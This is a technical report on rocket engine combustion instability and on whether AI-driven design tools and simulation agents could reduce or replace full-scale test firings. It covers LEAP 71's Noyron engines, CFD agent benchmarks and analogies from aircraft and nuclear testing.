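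Raptor has flown many times since 2019, in clusters of up to 33 on one booster. These flights should eventually provide a lot of evidence about its stability, but public accounts of engine failures rarely distinguish combustion instability from other causes. The drawback of the design is its complexity, since it needs two preliminary burners, and one of them produces hot, oxygen-rich gas that can set fire to ordinary metals.

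### Several small chambers

Hannum and colleagues observed in the 1960s that screech had become more common as chambers grew. Splitting one chamber into several reverses this trend. If $N$ chambers replace one with the same pressure and total cross-section, each is narrower by a factor of $\sqrt N$, and its tangential frequencies are higher by the same factor.

The Soviet RD-170 produces somewhat more thrust than the F-1 from four chambers fed by one set of pumps. A single chamber with the same total cross-section would be twice as wide, which would lower the first tangential mode from about 2,040 Hz to 1,020 Hz. The four small chambers have twice as much wall to cool as one large chamber of the same length, and they need four injectors and more plumbing. The engineers still had to test the injectors for stability.

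Small chambers can also become unstable. Spencer was surprised that NASA provoked screech in the Space Shuttle's small steering thrusters. He also describes the upper-stage engine of the Soyuz rocket, which has felt ribs glued inside its chamber to prevent a rare instability at start-up. The ribs damp the gas motion and then burn away. Even the narrow BKD chamber screeches. Raising a chamber's frequencies helps only if its injectors and flames respond weakly at the new frequencies.

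Clusters also increase the chance of a failure. If each chamber has a 0.5% chance of going unstable and the chambers behave independently, four of them have about a 2% chance of at least one instability. The second Ariane rocket was lost because one of its four engines failed. A cluster can protect better against failure if the remaining engines can finish the job and the failed one does not damage its neighbours. Small chambers also make it easier to gather evidence, because engineers can afford to fire many more of them.

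### Rotating detonation engines

A rotating detonation engine uses a spinning wave as its normal way of burning propellant. The combustion chamber is usually a narrow ring. A detonation, a shock wave sustained by the burning just behind it, travels around the ring while fresh propellant flows in behind it for the next pass. At 2,000 m/s, a wave in a ring 20 cm across makes about 3,200 turns per second. In principle, burning at the higher pressure behind the shock extracts more work from the same propellant.

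In 2023 NASA fired such an engine for 251 seconds at more than 5,800 pounds of thrust. The American company Venus Aerospace flew a small rocket with one in May 2025. SatNews' *CycloKinetics and Venus Aerospace Complete Initial Hot-Fire Testing of CycloRP Fuel* (2026) reports that the company had completed initial hot-fire tests with a new fuel by 1 September 2026. These tests show that the engines can run, but completing initial tests isn't evidence of a performance gain or of how much disturbance the wave can tolerate.

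This approach creates a different stability problem, because the wave has to keep going. In experiments, the number of waves or their direction can change with the flow and mixture. As each wave passes, its pressure can briefly stop the flow through the injector. In the example above, the injector then has about 0.3 ms to recover and refill the ring, or half that if there are two waves. The feed system can also develop oscillations. Cooling is difficult too, because the walls are exposed to strong pressure waves and intense heating throughout the firing, conditions that occur in an ordinary engine only when something has gone wrong.

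### How much margin is enough

Engineers can calculate part of the margin without firing an engine. Mitchell, in *Combustion stability with baffles, absorbers and velocity sensitive combustion*, developed models that calculate how quickly a wave decays in a chamber with baffles or absorbers. The models express the stability limits in terms of how strongly the flame responds, which the user has to supply. *Calculations of combustion response profiles and oscillations* calculates how large the oscillations in burning rate must be to sustain a wave in the Space Shuttle's main engine, and how baffles and absorbers change that threshold. It also estimates the actual response from models of injection, atomization and vaporization, so the result again depends on the spray.

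In the Purdue trial, a large enough safety factor would have covered this uncertainty. In the acoustic model, the rig's own damping was 962 per second. The simulated flame's contribution of about 615 seemed to leave a comfortable margin, but the corrected value was 1,107, more than the damping. A safety factor of 2 would have required damping of 1,230, so the designer would have added absorbers and the chamber would have been stable. A factor of 1.5 would have required only 923, which the rig already met, so the designer would have added nothing and the chamber would have oscillated.

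A factor of two would have worked without anyone knowing the exact response. But the simulation's error, a factor of 1.8, was known only from the firing, and another injector might need a factor of three. The factor also has to cover large disturbances, because in a bistable chamber the flame's driving grows faster than the losses once the wave is big enough. It must cover differences between copies of the same design too. Phillips had two injectors that were meant to be identical, but one was considerably less stable, probably because of small manufacturing variations.

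A very large safety factor would cover more of these unknowns, but it would require more cooling, pump power or weight, or reduce efficiency. The Space Shuttle's main engine carried baffles and resonators that turned out to be unnecessary. The M-1's designers also added baffles as a precaution, but they still had to make the full-size chamber screech to find out how much margin they had.

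## Whether a superhuman designer could skip full-scale firings

Engineers have always had to judge how much margin an engine needs. Since 2024, software has taken over part of that work and designed several small rocket engines that ran on their first firing. A much more capable designer might design a large engine that way and send it to the launch pad without a test firing.

### Engines designed by Noyron

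The engines come from LEAP 71, a Dubai company that the aerospace engineer Josefine Lissner and the entrepreneur Lin Kayser founded in 2023. LEAP 71 describes its work as AI, but its program, Noyron, is not a language model. *LEAP71 presents Noyron large computer model for engineering* describes it as a bundle of expert knowledge, rules of physics and manufacturing specifications, which people coded by hand. According to TCT Magazine's *Behind the scenes at world first hot fire test* (2024), Lissner drew on her own training and on 120 academic journals. The user enters the propellants, thrust and chamber pressure, and Noyron works out the engine's shape, predicts its temperatures and pressures, and produces a file for a 3D printer.

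The first engine had 5 kN of thrust and burned kerosene with liquid oxygen. The founders switched to these propellants from alcohol and nitrous oxide two weeks before manufacturing. On 14 June 2024, engineers at a test site in Westcott, England, fired the engine for 3.5 seconds with extra fuel to keep it cooler, then for 12 seconds at its intended mixture. LEAP 71 (2024) reports that the engine reached steady temperatures and came out intact. Airborne Engineering, which operates the site, also records a long burn at 5 kN in *LOX/Kerosene engine test for LEAP71* (2024).

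One of Noyron's predictions proved wrong before anyone lit the engine. In a cold flow test, which pushes fluid through the engine without burning anything, the engineers wanted 0.67 kg per second through the cooling channels but got 0.583, or 13% less, with the valve fully open. LEAP 71 blamed the rough walls of the printed channels, which were as narrow as 0.8 mm, and changed Noyron's rules for later engines.

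LEAP 71 says Noyron designed the engine "without human intervention". A University of Sheffield team gave Lissner practical feedback while she developed the code, and the university says its guidance ensured the design worked first time. Both statements can be true if LEAP 71 means only the step from specification to drawing.

Several larger engines followed. The table compares them with the F-1, which had a thrust of 6,770 kN. An aerospike is an engine whose exhaust expands along a central spike instead of inside a bell-shaped nozzle.

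| Engine | Thrust | Share of the F-1's thrust | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kerosene, bell nozzle | 5 kN | 1/1,350 | Burns of 3.5 and 12 seconds |
| Kerosene, aerospike | 5 kN | 1/1,350 | Fired at the first attempt |
| Methane, bell nozzle | 20 kN | 1/340 | Steady running |
| Methane, aerospike | 20 kN | 1/340 | One burn, then start-up problems |
| Methane, aerospike | 200 kN | 1/34 | Built, no known firing |

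The company fired the small aerospike on 18 December 2024, as one of four engines it tested in four days, according to 3D ADEPT's *LEAP 71 successfully hot fire tests 3D printed aerospike engine*. The two 20 kN engines went from specification to firing in under three weeks. Payload's *Can computers and Russian engineers build a reusable rocket in Dubai* reports that the American company Relativity Space took about two years or more to first fire its methane engine, which was much larger.

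The 200 kN engine is for the upper stage of a reusable rocket that Aspire Space is developing. The company announced in March that the engine was built and would fire later in the year (Aspire Space, 2026). An earlier target on its website was the third quarter. There seems to be no public report of a firing as of early December 2026. A summary of a Fast Company article on thenote.app describes the engine as ready but without a test site, though this second-hand account is weak evidence of why no firing has been reported. LEAP 71 also plans a 2,000 kN bell-nozzle engine, according to Zawya's *LEAP 71 scales computational rocket engine development to meganewton class thrust*. That engine would have about 30% of the F-1's thrust.

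### What success at small size shows

The firings show that coded rules can get the cooling, the structure and the basic flow of a small engine right in a few weeks. They provide much less evidence about instability. The published accounts report temperatures, pressures, thrust and efficiency, but no bomb tests or damp times. Fraunhofer ILT's *AI-engineered, additively manufactured copper aerospike engine* says the December 2024 firing validated "ignition stability", which presumably means that the engine lit reliably, not that it would recover from a disturbance.

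Size matters because smaller chambers resonate at higher frequencies. An engine's thrust is roughly 1.5 times the product of its chamber pressure and throat area, so at 50 bar, a thrust of 20 kN needs a throat about 6 cm across. If the chamber is twice as wide as the throat, the simple formula puts its first tangential mode at nearly 6,000 Hz, more than ten times the F-1's frequency. If Spencer is right that flames respond weakly at such high frequencies, the same injector pattern could be harmless in this engine and destructive in a large one. Small engines can still screech, as DLR's narrow BKD chamber did, but most small engines designed by people also run without screeching.

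The ring-shaped chamber of an aerospike changes the calculation. In a narrow ring of average diameter $D$, the longest wave that fits has one wavelength around the circumference, so

$$f=\frac{c}{\pi D}$$

This is 54% of the frequency of a round chamber of the same width. A ring 50 cm across would oscillate at about 760 Hz. Aspire Space says the 200 kN engine is one metre tall but doesn't give the width of its ring, so the true frequency could be quite different. Still, this engine could be the first of LEAP 71's designs with a mode near the frequencies at which the F-1 was unstable. Its first firing might therefore provide more evidence about instability than all the earlier firings, especially if the engineers set off a bomb.

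3D Printing Industry's *LEAP 71 Tests AI-Generated 20 kN Methalox Rocket Engines* reports a combustion efficiency above 93% for the bell-nozzle engine and says the company was pleased with this for a first firing. In the F-1, the changes that gained the last few per cent of efficiency sometimes brought the instability back. An injector that is stable at 93% would therefore need testing again after any change to raise its efficiency.

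The 20 kN aerospike's start-up problems could matter more. The engine reached its full pressure of 50 bar but ran only once. TCT Magazine's *LEAP 71 successfully tests two different 20kN methalox rocket engines* says the company will add an advanced ignition system to improve starting and stopping. The article does not say what went wrong, and many start-up problems are unrelated to acoustic waves.

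### AI agents that run flow simulations

Noyron applies rules its makers wrote. A superhuman designer would also have to run simulations, notice when they were wrong and fix them. Language-model agents can now do some of this.

*EasyFoam* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents on 100 simulation tasks in OpenFOAM, a widely used free program for computing flows. The tasks included supersonic jets, bubbles, pumps and cars. The best agent completed 72 of the simulations, and 62 were numerically sound. Only seven gave results that met the requirements for the quantity of interest, such as a force or a flow rate, and six passed every check. None of the other three agents passed every check on any task.

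All four agents used DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which is not among the strongest models of late 2026, so the best agents would probably score higher. The gap between 72 and 6 matters more. A simulation can run to the end and look settled even when the agent has chosen the wrong physical model or boundary. The benchmark had reference results that exposed such errors, but a new engine would have none until someone fired it.

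Scores also depend heavily on how familiar the tasks are. *Does a completed simulation run mean a usable urban wind result* (2026) cites earlier results for ChatCFD, one of the four agents, on 315 cases, mostly from tutorials or small variations on existing cases. ChatCFD completed 82.1% of those simulations and got the physics right in 68.1%. On Yin and colleagues' harder tasks, it completed 13% and passed none, although the two tests also differed in other ways.

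Agents do better when engineers have already checked the procedure. In *A Case-Bundle Operating Model for Coding Agents in OpenFOAM-Based CFD*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.5 to simulate the liquid flow through 140 injector designs. The engineers and the agent built the procedure together and checked it on three designs. The agent then ran the other 137 on a remote supercomputer and repaired its scripts when jobs failed. For each injector, it calculated the spray angle, the liquid film thickness and the distance at which the film broke up.

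These quantities are useful because they help determine the droplet size and therefore the time lag. But the simulations did not include combustion. Xiao and colleagues checked that the runs had finished and produced the expected files, and the engineers remained responsible for deciding whether the physics was valid. An agent that can simulate 140 injectors can presumably simulate 14,000, but any error in the formula for film breakup would be repeated in all of them.

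### How far reasoning can replace data

A superhuman designer might get around this by learning far more from existing data. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, makes an extreme version of this argument in *That Alien Message* (2008). He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame. He thinks human scientists use only a tiny part of the information in their observations.

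The pseudonymous physicist titotal replied in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023) that Newton's and Einstein's theories predict the same three frames, with any difference far too small for a camera to resolve. The frames therefore can't be evidence for Einstein's theory over Newton's. Yudkowsky claimed only that Einstein's theory would be under consideration, so he and titotal could both be right. But an engine designer needs to know which hypothesis is true. Engineers already know that lags of 0.88 ms and 0.97 ms are both possible, but not which one their injector has.

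Yudkowsky's point does apply to firing records, which contain more than engineers once got out of them. Combustion noise constantly nudges each acoustic mode, and the mode rings slightly after every nudge. If its free oscillations decay as $e^{-\alpha t}$, the noise has a peak at the mode's frequency with a width of

$$\Delta f=\frac{\alpha}{\pi}$$

measured at half its maximum power. The decay rate of 67 per second that corresponds to the F-1's damp-time limit gives a peak 21 Hz wide. An analyst can therefore estimate the damping of small waves without setting off a bomb. In the ideal case of one mode, random nudges and a perfect sensor, the relative error after $T$ seconds is about $1/\sqrt{\alpha T}$, so ten seconds of quiet running would give the damping to within about 4%.

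The same record says very little about large waves. In the simple equation for a chamber with two stable states, the effective damping at amplitude $A$ is

$$\sigma\left(1-\frac{A^2}{A_t^2}\right)$$

where $A_t$ is the threshold above which the oscillation grows, ignoring the term that finally stops the growth. Suppose the noise is 1% of the chamber pressure and the threshold is 20%. The threshold then changes the damping of the noise by only 0.25%. Measuring the damping that precisely would take at least 40 minutes of firing, even in the ideal case, and everything else that affects the damping would have to stay constant to within 0.25%. Real propellant flows vary by more than that. A cleverer analyst can't recover the threshold from a short quiet record, because the record barely depends on it. One bomb larger than the threshold would reveal it in a fraction of a second.

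This fits the view of Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He expects powerful AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10, but he also lists limits on what intelligence can do, including the speed of physical experiments, missing data and chaotic systems. His example of missing data is particle physics, where theorists have plenty of ideas but too little accelerator data to choose among them. He thinks intelligence can loosen these limits over time by inventing better experiments. For engines, that would mean learning more from each firing and answering many questions on small rigs. This supports the idea that a superhuman designer could greatly reduce full-scale firings, but not eliminate them.

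### What vastly more computing would buy

In *Bandgaps, Brains, and Bioweapons* (2023), titotal argues that computing has hard limits too. Exact quantum calculations for a material become exponentially harder as the number of electrons grows, so scientists use approximations and run experiments to learn where they fail.

In an engine, this problem affects calculations of reaction rates and the properties of dense fluids, but chemists can measure both in the laboratory without firing an engine. The computation needed to simulate the flow grows much more slowly, as a power of the grid's resolution rather than exponentially.

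A rough estimate shows what it would take to compute the F-1's spray directly instead of relying on formulas for droplets. With ten cells across each 0.15 mm droplet, the chamber needs about 300 trillion cells, compared with about 200 trillion in Wilfong and colleagues' largest test of exhaust plumes. The cells would be 15 micrometres wide, so each time step could last about a nanosecond, and simulating a 45 ms recovery from a bomb would take 45 million steps. At 45 million operations per cell per step, the figure for Guo and colleagues' neural networks, the whole run comes to

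$$3\times10^{14}\times4.5\times10^{7}\times4.5\times10^{7}\approx6\times10^{29}\ \text{operations}$$

That would take about 3,400 years at the best speed of China's LingSheng supercomputer. A machine ten thousand times as fast would finish in four months. The thin sheets of liquid that break up into droplets would need even smaller cells, so the simulation would actually take longer, perhaps by a large factor, though better algorithms might shorten it.

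The strongest argument for replacing experiments with computing is that a designer with such a machine would no longer need the least certain formulas in a kerosene simulation. But the simulation would still need to start from the right injector shape, and the right flow and temperature at each hole.

### The drawing and the built engine

Even a perfect simulation of the drawing for LEAP 71's first engine would have described a somewhat different engine from the one that was built. According to TCT Magazine, the machinists ran out of time and left some inner bores unfinished by 2.3 mm. Nobody had scanned the channels after removing the leftover metal powder, so nobody knew whether they were clear. On the morning of the test, the engineers put the chamber in an ultrasonic bath and specks of metal came out.

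A superhuman designer could argue for measuring the engine instead of firing it. X-ray scanners can record the inside of a printed part, so the designer could simulate each engine as built. Cold flow tests also find many faults. One such test found the 13% shortfall in LEAP 71's engine, and in a second test a few minutes later the flow came within about 2% of the target. The engineers thought the first run might have cleaned out the channels.

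Cold tests can catch most manufacturing errors, but they can't show how the engine changes as it heats up. Some of these changes are too small to matter. A hole in copper widens by only about 0.3% when the metal warms by 200°C, which should be harmless in a well-damped engine. Erosion, deposits and a baffle that slowly burns away are harder to predict. Cold tests also can't show how the spray behaves in hot gas at full pressure. A rig with one full-size injector element can reproduce some of those conditions, so much of the missing information could come from smaller hot-fire tests.

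Rare triggers are harder to deal with, because a designer could run a million simulated starts with bubbles, surges and stuck valves and still leave out the disturbance that occurs in flight.

A designer could avoid needing a list of triggers by designing a chamber with no second stable state. But to confirm that no such state exists, the designer must know how the flame responds to very large waves, for which models have the least data. Siren rigs can supply some of that data at small scale, but setting off a bomb in the chamber is still the most direct way to check a large one.

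### Aircraft and nuclear weapons

Other fields have replaced some full-scale tests with analysis. Aircraft makers calculate the loads on a wing in thousands of flight conditions that they never test. US rules require them to test a structure's strength unless experience has shown that their method of analysis is reliable for that kind of structure.

The rules for jet engines are similar. Makers have to show that an engine can lose a blade without endangering the aircraft. The rules require two engine tests, one for a compressor or fan blade and one for a turbine blade. Makers may replace the test that would unbalance the engine less with an analysis based on rig tests, component tests or service experience, but they still have to run the other on a real engine.

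Full-scale tests still reveal errors in good calculations. In 2006 Airbus bent the wing of an A380 until it broke. The wing had to withstand 1.5 times the greatest load expected in service, but it broke at about 1.45 times that load. Airbus then reinforced the wing. It didn't have to break a second one, because it could use analysis corrected by the first test to show that the new version was strong enough.

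A small calculation error matters more for a flame than for a wing. If a wing is 3% weaker than expected, it breaks at a load 3% lower, which a safety margin can cover. But if a flame's lag is 10% longer than expected, the flame may drive a wave that it should have damped. Margins can help here too, but the designer has to know how strongly the flame could respond in the worst case.

When the United States built the first nuclear weapons, it could skip a full-scale test of the design that tolerated errors, but it had to test the one that was sensitive to them. The uranium bomb it dropped on Hiroshima in August 1945 fired one piece of uranium into another. Its designers were confident that this would work, and they had too little uranium to spare for a test. The plutonium bomb had to squeeze a sphere of metal almost perfectly evenly, so the same laboratory tested that design in the New Mexico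 desert three weeks before Hiroshima.

The weapon designers later made a large error because their calculations left out some of the physics. They expected the 1954 Castle Bravo test to produce an explosion of about 6 megatons, but it produced 15, because they had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing. More precise arithmetic would not have corrected the error without a change to that assumption.

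The best-known example of simulation replacing full-scale tests is the US nuclear weapons program, which stopped test explosions in September 1992 after 1,054 of them. Its laboratories have since assessed the weapons every year using simulations, experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion, and inspections of disassembled weapons. But the laboratories check their codes against decades of test records, and they mostly maintain or modify weapons whose nuclear designs date from the testing era. They also have had no nuclear explosion to confirm that their assessments are right.

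The closest equivalent for rockets would be to rebuild the F-1 with small changes, using the records of its roughly 3,200 firings. A designer might reasonably skip much of the rebuilt engine's development testing. A new 7,000 kN engine with a different propellant and a new kind of injector would have no such records.

The landing of NASA's Curiosity rover on Mars in 2012 is a better example for those who want to skip tests. A rocket-powered crane lowered the rover on cables, and the engineers could not rehearse the full sequence on Earth because of its stronger gravity and thicker air. The landing worked the first time, but the engineers had tested the parachute and radar separately and had hot-fired the landing engines, which are the part most relevant to this report.

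### How a designer could earn trust

A model's confidence estimate is poor evidence that its prediction is correct for an engine unlike those in its data. A designer can run several models and treat differences between their predictions as a warning, but models that leave out the same process can give the same wrong answer. A record of correct forecasts would be better evidence.

LEAP 71 is in a good position to build one. It fired an engine about every four weeks for 18 months and deliberately varied the designs. "If you test enough rockets, you'll have a model that works," Kayser told TCT Magazine. The company could publish each engine's expected frequencies and damp time before firing it, then set off a bomb during the test. Lissner says Noyron now gets small kerosene engines right first time and is close to doing so with methane, which suggests the company doesn't assume success with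 one fuel carries over to another.

How long the record must be depends on what a failure costs. Suppose that a set of confirming firings costs \$20 million, and that losing a rocket and its payload to an instability costs \$500 million. Skipping the firings then saves money only if the chance of instability is below

$$\frac{20}{500}=4\%$$

To show with 95% confidence that such forecasts fail less than 4% of the time, the designer needs 74 correct ones in a row. At one engine every four weeks, that would take nearly six years. The prices are invented. The statistics apply only to engines similar to those in the record, so correct forecasts for seventy-four 20 kN engines would provide little reassurance about a 7,000 kN engine. A few correct forecasts for large engines would be better evidence, but checking each one would require a full-scale firing.

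This argument is about money, and it doesn't transfer directly to a rocket with people on board. It also assumes the firings are useful only as a check for instability. In practice, they also test the pumps, valves, seals and cooling, so they reduce more than just the risk of instability.

### No firings, fewer firings or only confirming firings

The most ambitious way to skip full-scale firings is to do none before flight. The engine would then fire for the first time under a rocket, with fewer sensors than on a test stand, and a failure would cost much more. That could make sense for a cheap uncrewed rocket, or for an engine that differs only slightly from one with a long record. For a new large engine, the designer would need good reason to be confident about how the flame responds at full scale, and nobody has yet shown how to get that from small tests alone.

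A cluster of small engines partly avoids the problem, because each engine can be tested at full scale in a small firing. But matching the thrust of one F-1 would take about 340 of LEAP 71's 20 kN engines, all sharing the rocket's feed system.

Reducing the number of full-scale firings is a much easier goal than eliminating them, and it would be useful even if each firing cost as much as it does now. TCT Magazine was told of engines that took two months to develop and then waited up to 18 months for a test stand. If a designer can produce a new engine in three weeks, the wait for a stand becomes the main delay. Engineers ran most of Project First's roughly 2,000 tests to find a design that worked. Better models could rule out many of the bad designs before anyone built them, and even a model that picked the better of two injectors only 80% of the time would save a lot of propellant.

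In the third version, designers search for a design using computers and small rigs, and fire the full engine only to confirm the result. Some firings already have a similar role. ESA's *Prometheus reusable rocket engine fires up at improved test bench* describes firings that validated a new way of making a European engine's combustion chamber.

Tests can confirm stability only if they could also show that the designer was wrong. A designer could set off three bombs in each of two engines at the rated condition and at each of the four extremes of thrust and mixture, for a total of 30 bombs. If the chamber recovers every time, the chance of failure is at most about 10% per bomb, treating the conditions as alike. The designer would learn more from the pressure records than from the count, because the records would show whether the chamber recovered as quickly as the model predicted. A chamber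 that took 40 ms to recover when the model predicted 10 ms would meet the F-1's limit of 45 ms, but the designer would have good reason to keep testing.
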